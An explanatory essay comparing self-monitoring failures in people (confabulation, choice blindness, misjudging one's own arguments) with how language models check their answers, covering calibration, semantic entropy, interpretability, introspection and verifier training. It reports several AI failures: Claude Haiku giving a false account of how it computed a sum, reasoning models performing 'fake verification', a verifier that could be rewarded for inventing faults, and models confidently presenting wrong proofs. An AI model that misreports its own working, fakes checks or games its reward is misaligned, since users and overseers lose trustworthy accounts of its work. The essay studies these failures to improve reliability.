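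Signal strength can't be the only cue to whether something is real. *Imagery* (2026) points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects without believing in them. A sense of control might help people recognize an image as imagined, but Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, note that images sometimes come to mind involuntarily, and that people also control what they really see by paying attention to it. They conclude that the brain must weigh several cues. Dijkstra, Morales and Peters contrast the threshold account with a rival theory, in which a dedicated signal in the brain marks what is real. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* proposes that a mechanism for telling real from imagined signals also helps the brain learn.

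People seem to have little idea when this check has failed. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked 102 people, and then another 111, to look for stripes and rate their confidence on each trial. People were again more likely to report seeing stripes when they were imagining the same stripes. If they had sensed which sightings came from imagination, they should have been less confident in those sightings, but their confidence shifted along with their judgements. At the end of the experiment, participants showed some awareness that imagining had affected their answers. This awareness was unrelated to their confidence on individual trials, so a person could know about the bias without being able to tell which sightings to doubt.

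### Explaining one's own choices

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested P.S., a teenager whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two hemispheres of his brain to treat his epilepsy. After this operation, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. Speech comes mainly from the left hemisphere. The researchers flashed a snowy scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, and asked P.S. to point to related pictures. His left hand chose a shovel and his right hand a chicken. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

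P.S.'s left hemisphere had no information about the snowy scene, and more care could not have supplied it. He could still have said that he did not know why he had pointed to the shovel, but he gave no sign of doubt. He was one patient, and years of epilepsy may have changed his brain before the operation, so his case is weak evidence about other people.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that healthy people do something similar. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 shoppers which was the best. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have influenced them, almost all said no. In another study, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also favoured the right.

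Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people do not observe the causes of their choices and instead report what would plausibly cause such a choice. To get better evidence of this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had people read a job application and say how various facts, such as that the applicant had spilled coffee during an interview, had affected their opinion of her. Their reports had little to do with the measured effects, except when they judged her intelligence. The reports closely matched the guesses of people who had not read the application.

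Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each participant had read only one version of the application. The effect of the coffee appeared only when the researchers compared groups who had read different versions, so no participant could observe it. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon added in 1980 that people are more accurate when they report what they are thinking during a task than when they later explain why they did something.

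Another problem with the stocking study is that some shoppers may have been right about their own reasons. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that a shopper might go from left to right, preferring each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. She would end up with the rightmost pair, but she would be right that she had not chosen it for its position. Bortolotti, in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three shoppers who all say that their pair was the brightest. Sylvia's pair really did look brightest to her, perhaps because of where it lay, so she is right about her reason. Roberto has no idea what influenced him and makes up a reason. Swati thinks the interviewer wants a justification and does not try to say what caused her choice. All three end up with a false belief about the stockings, but only Roberto clearly confabulates about himself, and the original study cannot show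 how many shoppers were like him.

#### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues devised a way to get people to give explanations for their choices that were certain to be wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected.

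When people chose a face and were then secretly given a different one as their choice, they noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 70 per cent remained undetected even after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with a feature, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had. Johansson and Hall called the effect "choice blindness". They asked the people who had missed every swap whether they would notice such a trick, and 84 per cent thought they would.

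*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations of swapped and real choices did not differ significantly in features such as certainty, detail and emotion. This is weak evidence that people also make up their reasons for real choices, because true and invented explanations can use the same kind of language. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* cites findings of choice blindness in moral judgements and in people's reports of their own symptoms. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version, in which shoppers explained their preference for a jam or tea after the researchers had secretly swapped it for the other one.

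A person who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), using a computer task with eight swaps in 30 trials. They recorded what people said at the time and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards, they asked people to pick out the swapped pairs.

| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Black-and-white faces (23 people) |
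|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly identified as swapped | 3% | 9% |

With the colour photographs, most participants who said nothing had evidently noticed the swaps. Only ten of the 41 reported the first swap when it happened, but 31 identified it later. Of the ten who never reported anything, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for choices they had not made. These eight were not confabulating, because they knew their explanations were false.

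Grassi and colleagues conclude that people in such experiments are less blind to their own choices than earlier researchers thought. Their results with faces, the closest to the original study, support this less well. Even after the researchers told them about the trick, people failed to pick out most of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils did widen on these trials, but this could mean either that they noticed the swap and forgot it or that their brains registered it without their being aware of it. Unfamiliar faces are also hard to remember, so some people may have missed a swap because they no longer knew which face they had chosen.

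Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013 and gave some people expert guidance in describing how they had chosen. Those people detected 80 per cent of the swaps. Evidently people could keep track of their choices, but usually did not do so closely enough to notice a swap.

### Judging one's own arguments

Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Hugo Mercier used a similar trick to study reasoning in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved short logic problems about a shop. For example, if none of the apples are organic, it follows that some of the shop's fruit is not organic. Participants wrote an argument for each answer, then judged answers and arguments that supposedly came from other people. On one problem, the researchers misreported what the participant had answered and presented the participant's actual answer and argument as someone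 else's.

Many people noticed that the argument was their own. Among those who did not, 56 per cent in the first experiment and 58 per cent in the second rejected it, even though they had written it a few minutes earlier.

These participants rejected their own arguments more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they were partly judging quality. The high rejection rate alone does not show good judgement, because they believed they had given a different answer, and people often reject arguments they disagree with. The result applies only to people who did not recognise their own work, and they may have been less committed to it from the start.

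The theory that Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber set out in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) predicts this pattern. They argue that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and justifying oneself to them. Speakers can start with a weak argument, because a listener who objects will show them where it needs work. Listeners have to be more demanding, or they would be easy to mislead. On this theory, people are poor at checking their own reasons when alone but good at checking each other's.

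Group experiments support the theory. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show, for example, E, K, 4 and 7, and students choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number breaks the rule, but most people choose 4 instead of 7. Working alone, 3 of 32 students (9 per cent) got it right, while 15 of 20 groups of five or six students (75 per cent) did. At the individual rate, a group of six has only about a 45 per cent chance of including someone who would have solved the puzzle alone (1 − (29/32)⁶), so the groups were not simply copying their best member.

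People can also offer bad reasons when they have a better one. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* describes an experiment in which participants accepted the surprising answer to a problem because the experimenters told them it was correct. When they had to convince someone else, none mentioned the experimenters, and they made up bad arguments instead. They may have wanted to look clever, which would fit a theory that connects reasoning with reputation.

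Critics dispute both parts of the theory. The psychologist Jonathan Evans replied to an earlier version that people also reason in order to think, for example when they plan alone for a future they have never experienced. People do not always judge arguments strictly, either. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* cites many studies in which people rated everyday arguments more highly when they agreed with the conclusion. A listener may therefore accept a bad argument from someone on her own side, and a group whose members all agree may do little checking.

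Logic puzzles show a similar pattern. *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?* gives this example: all famous musicians are creative, and all people who take drugs are creative, so all famous musicians take drugs. The conclusion does not follow, but many people accept such arguments because the conclusion is believable. They tend to examine the logic only when they find the conclusion unbelievable, and then they judge it more accurately. The pattern Trouche and colleagues observed may therefore depend less on whose argument it is than on whether people doubt its conclusion.

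### Why people miss their own errors

A person can fail to correct an error because she lacks the information to detect it, because she does not check, or because she notices it but says nothing. Each cause should respond to a different remedy.

| Cause | What should help | Best example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | New evidence, but not more effort | P.S. and the shovel |
| No check | A reward, a warning or a reason for doubt | Accepting one's own bad argument |
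| Silence | A private way to report the error | Swapped colour photographs |

People seem to check more when errors matter. According to *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia article, they examine where a memory came from more systematically when a mistake would have serious consequences, and rely on quick impressions for most everyday remembering. Grassi and colleagues found that a monetary reward made no difference to how many swaps people reported, but the reward was for choosing the more highly rated photograph, not for spotting a swap. Participants were also highly motivated without the money, so the experiment is a poor test of whether people could have checked better.

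A better test would pay people for each error of their own they caught and charge them for each correct answer they rejected. Without the charge, they could earn money by rejecting every answer. If payment helped them catch more errors without rejecting more correct answers, they must have had an ability they were not using. If it made no difference, they might lack the information they need to spot their errors, but the payment might also have been too small. Researchers could rule out the second explanation by showing that the same payment improved performance on a check people are known to be able to do, such as telling their own words from a partner's.

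The researchers could also vary whether they presented an answer as the participant's own or as someone else's, whatever its real source. If people accept an error when it is presented as their own but reject it when it is presented as a stranger's, they have enough information to detect it. Both groups would need to see equal numbers of right and wrong answers, since people who reject more of both under a stranger's name are more suspicious rather than better at detecting errors. A private button for reporting doubts would reveal errors that people notice but are reluctant to mention.

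No payment could have helped P.S. pass such a test by naming the snowy scene, but the researchers could have rewarded him for saying "I don't know" whenever he had no grounds for an explanation. If he had then stopped explaining his left hand's choices but kept explaining his right hand's correctly, he would have shown that he could recognise his own ignorance.

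## How well language models check what they produce

A language model computes a probability for every token, so researchers can look for signs of uncertainty that its replies don't show. The researchers who tested P.S. could ask him why he had pointed to the shovel, but they couldn't measure how certain his left hemisphere was of its answer. Researchers studying language models have also compared repeated answers, traced the models' internal activity and asked models to correct themselves.

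### Asking a model whether its answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed models their own answers and asked whether each was (A) true or (B) false. They treated the probability the model gave to option A, which they called "P(True)", as the model's estimate of how likely the answer was to be right.

Such an estimate can be well calibrated and still fail to pick out errors. A model that is right on 60 per cent of questions and reports 60 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well estimates separate the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random estimates score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

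Without examples to follow, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 per cent. With 20 examples in the prompt, it became reasonably calibrated, and answers the largest model rated above 50 per cent were right far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

Kadavath and colleagues then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The predictor scored 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 on a task that asked for the last word of a passage. Training on more kinds of task, including that one, raised the last-word score to 0.853. A predictor could do well by recognising which questions are hard for everyone, so the researchers compared two equally capable models trained on different text. Each was somewhat better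 at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests that it had learned a little about itself as well as about the questions.

These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the method. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested it in conversations and found that P(True) still ranked correct answers well. P(True) barely changed when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer, and changed mainly when a rival answer contradicted the model's. It is reasonable for a repeated question to have little effect, since repetition adds no evidence, but a contradiction may add none either if the other speaker is guessing.

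Users can't see the probabilities behind many commercial models' answers, so they ask the models to state their confidence as a percentage. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right for five reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, compared with 0.48 for other models. Overconfidence grew as the questions became harder.

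A model's stated confidence can correlate strongly with its accuracy without matching it. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 per cent and was right about 82 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material.

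*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models with a person on 200 questions, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who is right 82 per cent of the time scores about 0.148 by always stating 82 per cent and 0.173 by always stating 98. Two models scored better than the human tester, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. One tester can't represent people in general, but the result shows that not all models are poorly calibrated.

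Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a model to state its confidence reduced the average gap between the two from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent. The paper concludes that the pretrained model already contained a signal of its uncertainty and that training helped it put that signal into words. This supports the view that false answers are guesses.

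### Grouping answers by meaning

Another method compares several answers to the same question. Different wordings can mean the same thing, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

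−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The table applies this to ten invented answers to each of two questions.

| Question | Answers, with the number of times each occurred | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital is Paris" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
| When is Kalai's birthday? | "3 July" (4), "15 June" (3), "1 January" (3) | 1.09 | 1.09 |

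The wording varies equally in both rows, but only the birthday answers differ in meaning. A program could respond to the high score by withholding the answer or looking it up.

The method can separate answers that agree. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put the two in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

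Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True). However, it does not detect errors that a model repeats on every attempt, because their semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a correct answer repeated every time.

Consistent errors now seem to be a serious problem for the method. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested it on seven benchmarks in *From Tokens to Semantics*. For GPT-5.4, the standard version scored between 0.48 and 0.62, not much better than chance. Of the questions on which models hallucinated, 39 to 99 per cent, depending on the benchmark, had all their sampled answers fall into one group.

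Some of this failure may come from how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They used a numerical measure of similarity instead of testing whether each answer implied the other, so two summaries that differed in one important figure could end up in the same group. A graded measure that skipped the grouping raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques. But on difficult questions about finance and law, the graded measure reached only 0.54, while a method based on token probabilities reached 0.72. The benchmarks were small, with 30 to 200 examples each.

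Post-training is one likely reason for the uniform answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that all ten attempts at a question fell into a single group on 40 per cent of questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For one model, Qwen3-14B, the share was 28.5 per cent in the assistant version and 1 per cent in the base model. Other assistants showed almost none of this effect, so post-training does not always produce it. When it does, agreement between attempts is weaker evidence of whether the answer is right.

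An error can also make later errors look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy, an estimate of uncertainty, in long answers from four small models. It was 28 to 34 per cent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a series. For example, once a model has written that someone was born in 1950, the text supports saying that she turned 30 in 1980, even if the birth year was a guess.

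Chakrabarti's title overstates the disadvantage of larger models. In one set of tests, the rate of unsupported claims rose by 153 per cent over the course of an answer from the largest Qwen3 model and by only 14 per cent for the smallest. But the largest model's rate started at 11 per cent and the smallest's at 63 per cent, so these increases would bring them to about 28 and 72 per cent.

### Familiar names and missing facts

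P(True) and semantic entropy use probabilities from the model but don't explain what makes it answer or decline. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others. They then tested their findings by changing features in the model itself.

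Features that lead Haiku to decline a user's question are active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku recognises the name and answers "basketball". Asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replies that it doesn't know. When researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, Haiku answered that Batkin played chess.

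The same mechanism explains a type of false answer that occurs without any interference. When researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous image recognition paper that he had not written. The check responded to his familiar name rather than to the answer, so it switched off the refusal even though the model lacked the fact it needed.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features were active for names of athletes, films, cities and songs that the model could answer questions about, and others for names it could not. The researchers found these features in the base model, and changing them made the assistant version refuse more often or invent more answers. Pretraining can therefore produce a signal of familiarity, which is part of a check. A base model may not use this signal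 to decline questions, but post-training connects it to refusal.

These findings show more than a correlation, because the answers changed when the researchers changed the features. But Anthropic's team said their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Haiku is also an old model, and newer ones may work differently.

### Models' accounts of their own working

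The Anthropic study also examined how Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Haiku described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

Haiku's explanation that it used the schoolbook method was false, but checking its answer would not reveal this, because the schoolbook method gives the same sum. During training, Haiku learned to add and separately learned, from text written by people, how to explain addition. Nothing in that training compared its explanation with its computation.

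Models' reports about their internal states sometimes depend on those states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity for a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It very rarely claimed to notice an injected thought when Lindsey had injected nothing. This low rate of false claims matters because a model that always reported an injected thought would be right whenever there was one.

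In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

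The visible text was the same in both conditions, so the model must have used its earlier internal activity to judge whether the word was its own. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that language models have no explicit way to tell their own tokens from someone else's. Lindsey's result suggests that newer models have an implicit way, though it is unreliable and an experimenter can fool it. The experiment tested only whether a model can tell that it produced a word, so it does not show that a model can tell whether a statement is true.

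### Correcting answers without outside help

Asking a language model to review its answers can make them less accurate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve 200 school arithmetic problems, look for mistakes in its answers, and answer again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after the first review and to 89 after a second.

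Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This meant the model never revised a right answer, so its accuracy could not fall. With this method, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent.

A simple calculation shows why review is risky without such protection. If a model starts with accuracy a, spoils a share h of its right answers and repairs a share f of its wrong ones, its new accuracy is

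a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

Review helps only if it fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. This means (1 − a)f must be greater than ah, where a is the model's starting accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and h is the share of right answers it spoils. At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5 per cent, spoiling just 2 per cent of the right answers would cancel the benefit of fixing 42 per cent of the wrong ones. The more accurate a model is to begin with, the better its checking has to be for review to help.

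The result showed that prompting alone did not work for the models of 2023. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct answers, and these models' written reasoning often includes passages that appear to check earlier steps. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that describe most of this apparent checking as fake verification because it has little effect on the final answer.

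### Training models to check themselves

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of training small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. They rewarded some models for solving problems and others only for judging correctly whether their own solutions were right. The second group judged equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not do well by approving everything. Both groups then solved new problems and judged solutions from another model.

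| Model size (parameters) | Training | Problems solved | Solutions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Solving | 20.2% | 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Judging | 21.7% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | Solving | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| 3 billion | Judging | 29.5% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | Solving | 38.9% | 68.8% |
| 7 billion | Judging | 38.4% | 69.5% |

Before training, the models judged 45.6, 59.8 and 64.5 per cent of the solutions correctly. Training the smallest model to solve problems barely improved its judging, while training it to judge added nearly 17 points. The models trained to judge also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and the largest did so with about a quarter as much text.

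Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to generate does not improve self-checking to the same degree. The results for their largest model support this less strongly, because training it to solve problems improved its ability to judge another model's solutions by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5 points from training it to judge. The asymmetry may shrink as models grow, but they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and only on mathematics.

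The judging models also became better at recovering from mistakes that the researchers had inserted into partly finished solutions. This is better evidence of a working check than a passage that only looks like checking, because the check changed the result. The models learned to check their own work by training with an answer key, but they could then do it on problems without one.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, applied a similar idea to proofs, where a correct final answer does not show that the reasoning is right. Its developers trained a verifier to score proofs and list their faults. The verifier could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right low score even if it invented the faults, so they added a check on whether the faults were real. According to the developers, this raised the rated quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85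 to 0.96.

They then trained a generator to write a proof and assess it. Part of its reward depended on how accurately it assessed the proof, so it received more reward for admitting a fault than for falsely claiming success. The developers report that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a lot of computing to generate, check and refine many proofs. DeepSeek used the same data and reward method in a later general model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and reported that it also achieved a gold-medal score on the Olympiad.

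These results make the broad claim that models can't correct their own reasoning out of date. They don't contradict Huang and colleagues' experiment, which tested models without this training. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from self-checking, because better proof writing and more attempts would have raised the scores too.

Another approach uses the model's judgements to adjust its probabilities. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an answer can have a low probability because it is rare rather than wrong. A model asked for a noble gas is much more likely to say "helium" than "oganesson", although both are right.

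They correct for this by dividing the probability of an answer by its probability when the prompt asks for a wrong answer. Suppose a model is asked for a noble gas and gives a probability of 0.0005 to oganesson, which is right, and 0.01 to hydrogen, which is wrong. When asked for a gas that is not noble, it gives oganesson 0.000005 and hydrogen 0.2. The ratios are 100 for oganesson and 0.05 for hydrogen, so the correction correctly ranks oganesson above hydrogen.

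A version that takes less compute divides by the answer's probability when no question is given. On a test of following instructions, it raised the AUROC of one model's probabilities from 0.575 to 0.810 before any further training. Some of the apparent disagreement between generating and checking therefore came from how common the answers were.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to make the corrected probabilities rank answers as the models' own yes-or-no judgements did. The training also used some answers that the researchers had labelled right or wrong. Compared with the next-best method, it raised the correlation between the probabilities and the judgements by up to 27 points and the AUROC by up to 7.3 points, without making the judgements less accurate. But the researchers scored fixed lists of answers and did not show that training improved the model's first choice, which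 is the answer most users see.

### Which errors a checker catches

How well a model catches wrong answers depends on which model wrote them. *Variation in Verification* had 15 models judge one another's solutions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers from the weak model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while strong ones built a consistent argument on an early mistake.

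The difference is large in practice. Suppose two models are each right half the time, and a checker accepts 95 per cent of each model's right answers. If it rejects 68 per cent of one model's wrong answers, about 75 per cent of the answers it accepts from that model will be right. If it rejects only 17 per cent of the other model's wrong answers, about 53 per cent of those it accepts will be right, barely more than the 50 per cent without the check.

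A stronger checker helps most on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, even weak checkers recognise most right answers, and on the hardest mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65 per cent as checkers became stronger. The checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the one they were checking. In a sample of cases where checkers rejected right answers to hard problems, 39 per cent involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. Checking this way includes generating a solution, so it fails for some of the same reasons that generation does.

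Language models have particular difficulty judging their own answers. If a model produced a wrong date, such as 3 July, because its training made that date seem likely, the same training will make the date seem likely when the model checks the answer. The model has already filtered out the candidates it rates least plausible, which leaves the errors hardest for it to recognise. A model trained on different text may not share the mistake. *Variation in Verification* cites a concurrent study in which Lu and colleagues found that checking works particularly well when the generator and checker come from different model families.

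Some of the evidence that models are worse at checking their own answers has another possible explanation, however. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. The smaller models' errors may simply have been more obvious.

### How the comparison with people holds up

The table compares checking failures in models with similar failures in people. Models and people are alike in behaviour if they make the same kind of error, and alike in mechanism if the error arises in a similar way.

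| Models | People | Likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku named a paper because the author was familiar | People think they know an answer because the question is familiar | Behaviour, and possibly mechanism |
| Haiku described schoolbook addition | Shoppers gave plausible reasons for choosing stockings | Behaviour |
| Opus 4.1 accepted a planted word as intended | People defended a choice of photograph they had not made | Behaviour |
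| A false claim leads to others consistent with it | HW said he had adopted his children to explain his four-month marriage | Behaviour |
| Errors seem plausible to the model that made them | People accept their own weak arguments | Behaviour |

The first comparison is the strongest. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems and then decide quickly whether they could remember an answer or had to calculate it. People often thought they remembered the answer to a new problem when it used the numbers from a practised problem with a different operation. Like Haiku's check, their sense of knowing depended on the question and not on whether they had the answer. But nobody has shown that the brain uses anything like Haiku's circuit.

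Damage to the features that cause refusal should make a model invent more, which would resemble the loss of Schnider's filter. Damage to the features that recognise names should instead make it refuse more often, so the comparison with brain damage fits only part of the circuit.

Models and people give similar false explanations, but it is less clear that the causes are similar. Haiku's explanation came from training on human text, while Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may have drawn on common beliefs about why people buy things. The researchers could also check Haiku's explanation against its computation and see that it was wrong, which nobody could do with the shoppers.

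People and language models are least alike in how they judge their own work. Trouche and colleagues' participants often rejected their own arguments when they mistook them for someone else's. A model may find its own errors plausible even with no information about who wrote them. If so, telling it that a stranger wrote the answer would do little to help it find the errors, but a model with different training might find them.

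### What would show that a model has a separate check

Good calibration does not show that a model checks its answers separately from generating them, because its confidence may simply reflect the probabilities that produced the answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also points out that a calibrated model can keep making avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it generates.

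A separate check should contain information that the generator's probabilities do not. Researchers could test this by collecting right and wrong answers to which the model gave the same probability, corrected for how common the wording was, and asking the model to judge them. If it could tell which were right, the check would be adding information. Judgements no better than chance would probably be based on the same information as the probabilities.

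It should also be possible to separate generating from checking by damaging a language model, as brain damage does in amnesic patients. One change should remove the check but leave the facts, and another should remove facts but leave the model able to notice that they are missing. Anthropic's experiment with the name Michael Batkin is partial evidence, because changing a few features made the model invent an answer instead of refusing. A full test would need thousands of questions, and would have to show that the features respond to missing facts even when the name is familiar, as Karpathy's was.

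The training studies give mixed evidence on whether language models check content separately from generating it. Training a model to state its confidence greatly improved its calibration but had little effect on its accuracy, which is consistent with a separate check. Training Chen and colleagues' models to judge solutions also taught them to solve problems, so the two abilities must overlap considerably. Both results could hold for one network if it had a shared store of mathematical skill and a smaller component that assesses whether the result is reliable. Researchers could test this by training a model to judge solutions and then disabling the components that changed most. If its judging returned to the earlier level but it still solved the additional problems, the check would be at least partly separate from the generator.

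## What this implies for reliability

An imperfect check can still make answers more reliable. Suppose a share p of the candidate answers is right, and a verifier accepts a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones. The share of accepted candidates that are right is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If 70 of 100 candidates are right and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of right candidates and 20 per cent of wrong ones, it accepts 63 right candidates and 6 wrong ones. About 91 per cent of what it accepts is right. If only 20 of the 100 are right, the same verifier accepts 18 right candidates and 16 wrong ones, so only about 53 per cent of what it accepts is right.

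Success rates that low do occur on hard problems. In February 2026, mathematicians gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but expert reviewers found only two correct.

The most effective way to improve a verifier in such cases is to make it reject more wrong answers. In the second example, reducing b from 20 to 2 per cent would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 53 to 92 per cent. Accepting every right answer would raise the share only to 56 per cent.

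### Trying again until something passes

A program can keep generating candidates for a problem until the verifier accepts one. This makes it more likely to end up with an answer, but an accepted answer is no more likely to be right, because each new candidate has the same chances of being right and of fooling the verifier. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the chance that a program submits a right answer after generating N candidates and choosing at random among those accepted:

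[pa / s] · [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ], where s = pa + (1 − p)b

Here, s is the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate. The table shows the formula's results for the harder example, in which p is 0.2 and s is 0.34.

| Candidates generated | At least one is right | The program submits a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 52% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 53% |

Real systems show a similar gap. Iyengar reports that an older model, Llama-3-8B, eventually generated a right answer to 98 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test, but its most common answer was right for only about 43 per cent of them.

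Over a set of problems, retrying until the verifier accepts an answer can even make accepted answers less reliable. For example, if p is 0.7 for 100 problems and 0.2 for another 100, the verifier accepts 103 answers after one attempt at each, and 81 of them (79 per cent) are right. With unlimited attempts, every problem gets an accepted answer, and about 144 of the 200 (72 per cent) are right. The extra attempts add about 63 right answers and 34 wrong ones, a lower proportion of right answers than the first attempts gave, because most of the extra attempts go to the hard problems. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, one attempt at each problem gives a net gain of 15 and unlimited attempts give a net loss of about 23.

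Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in computer programs. They used the ordinary tests from two programming benchmarks as the verifier, then ran more thorough tests to see which accepted programs worked. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the ordinary tests and fail the thorough ones. Some weak models, however many attempts they had, could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

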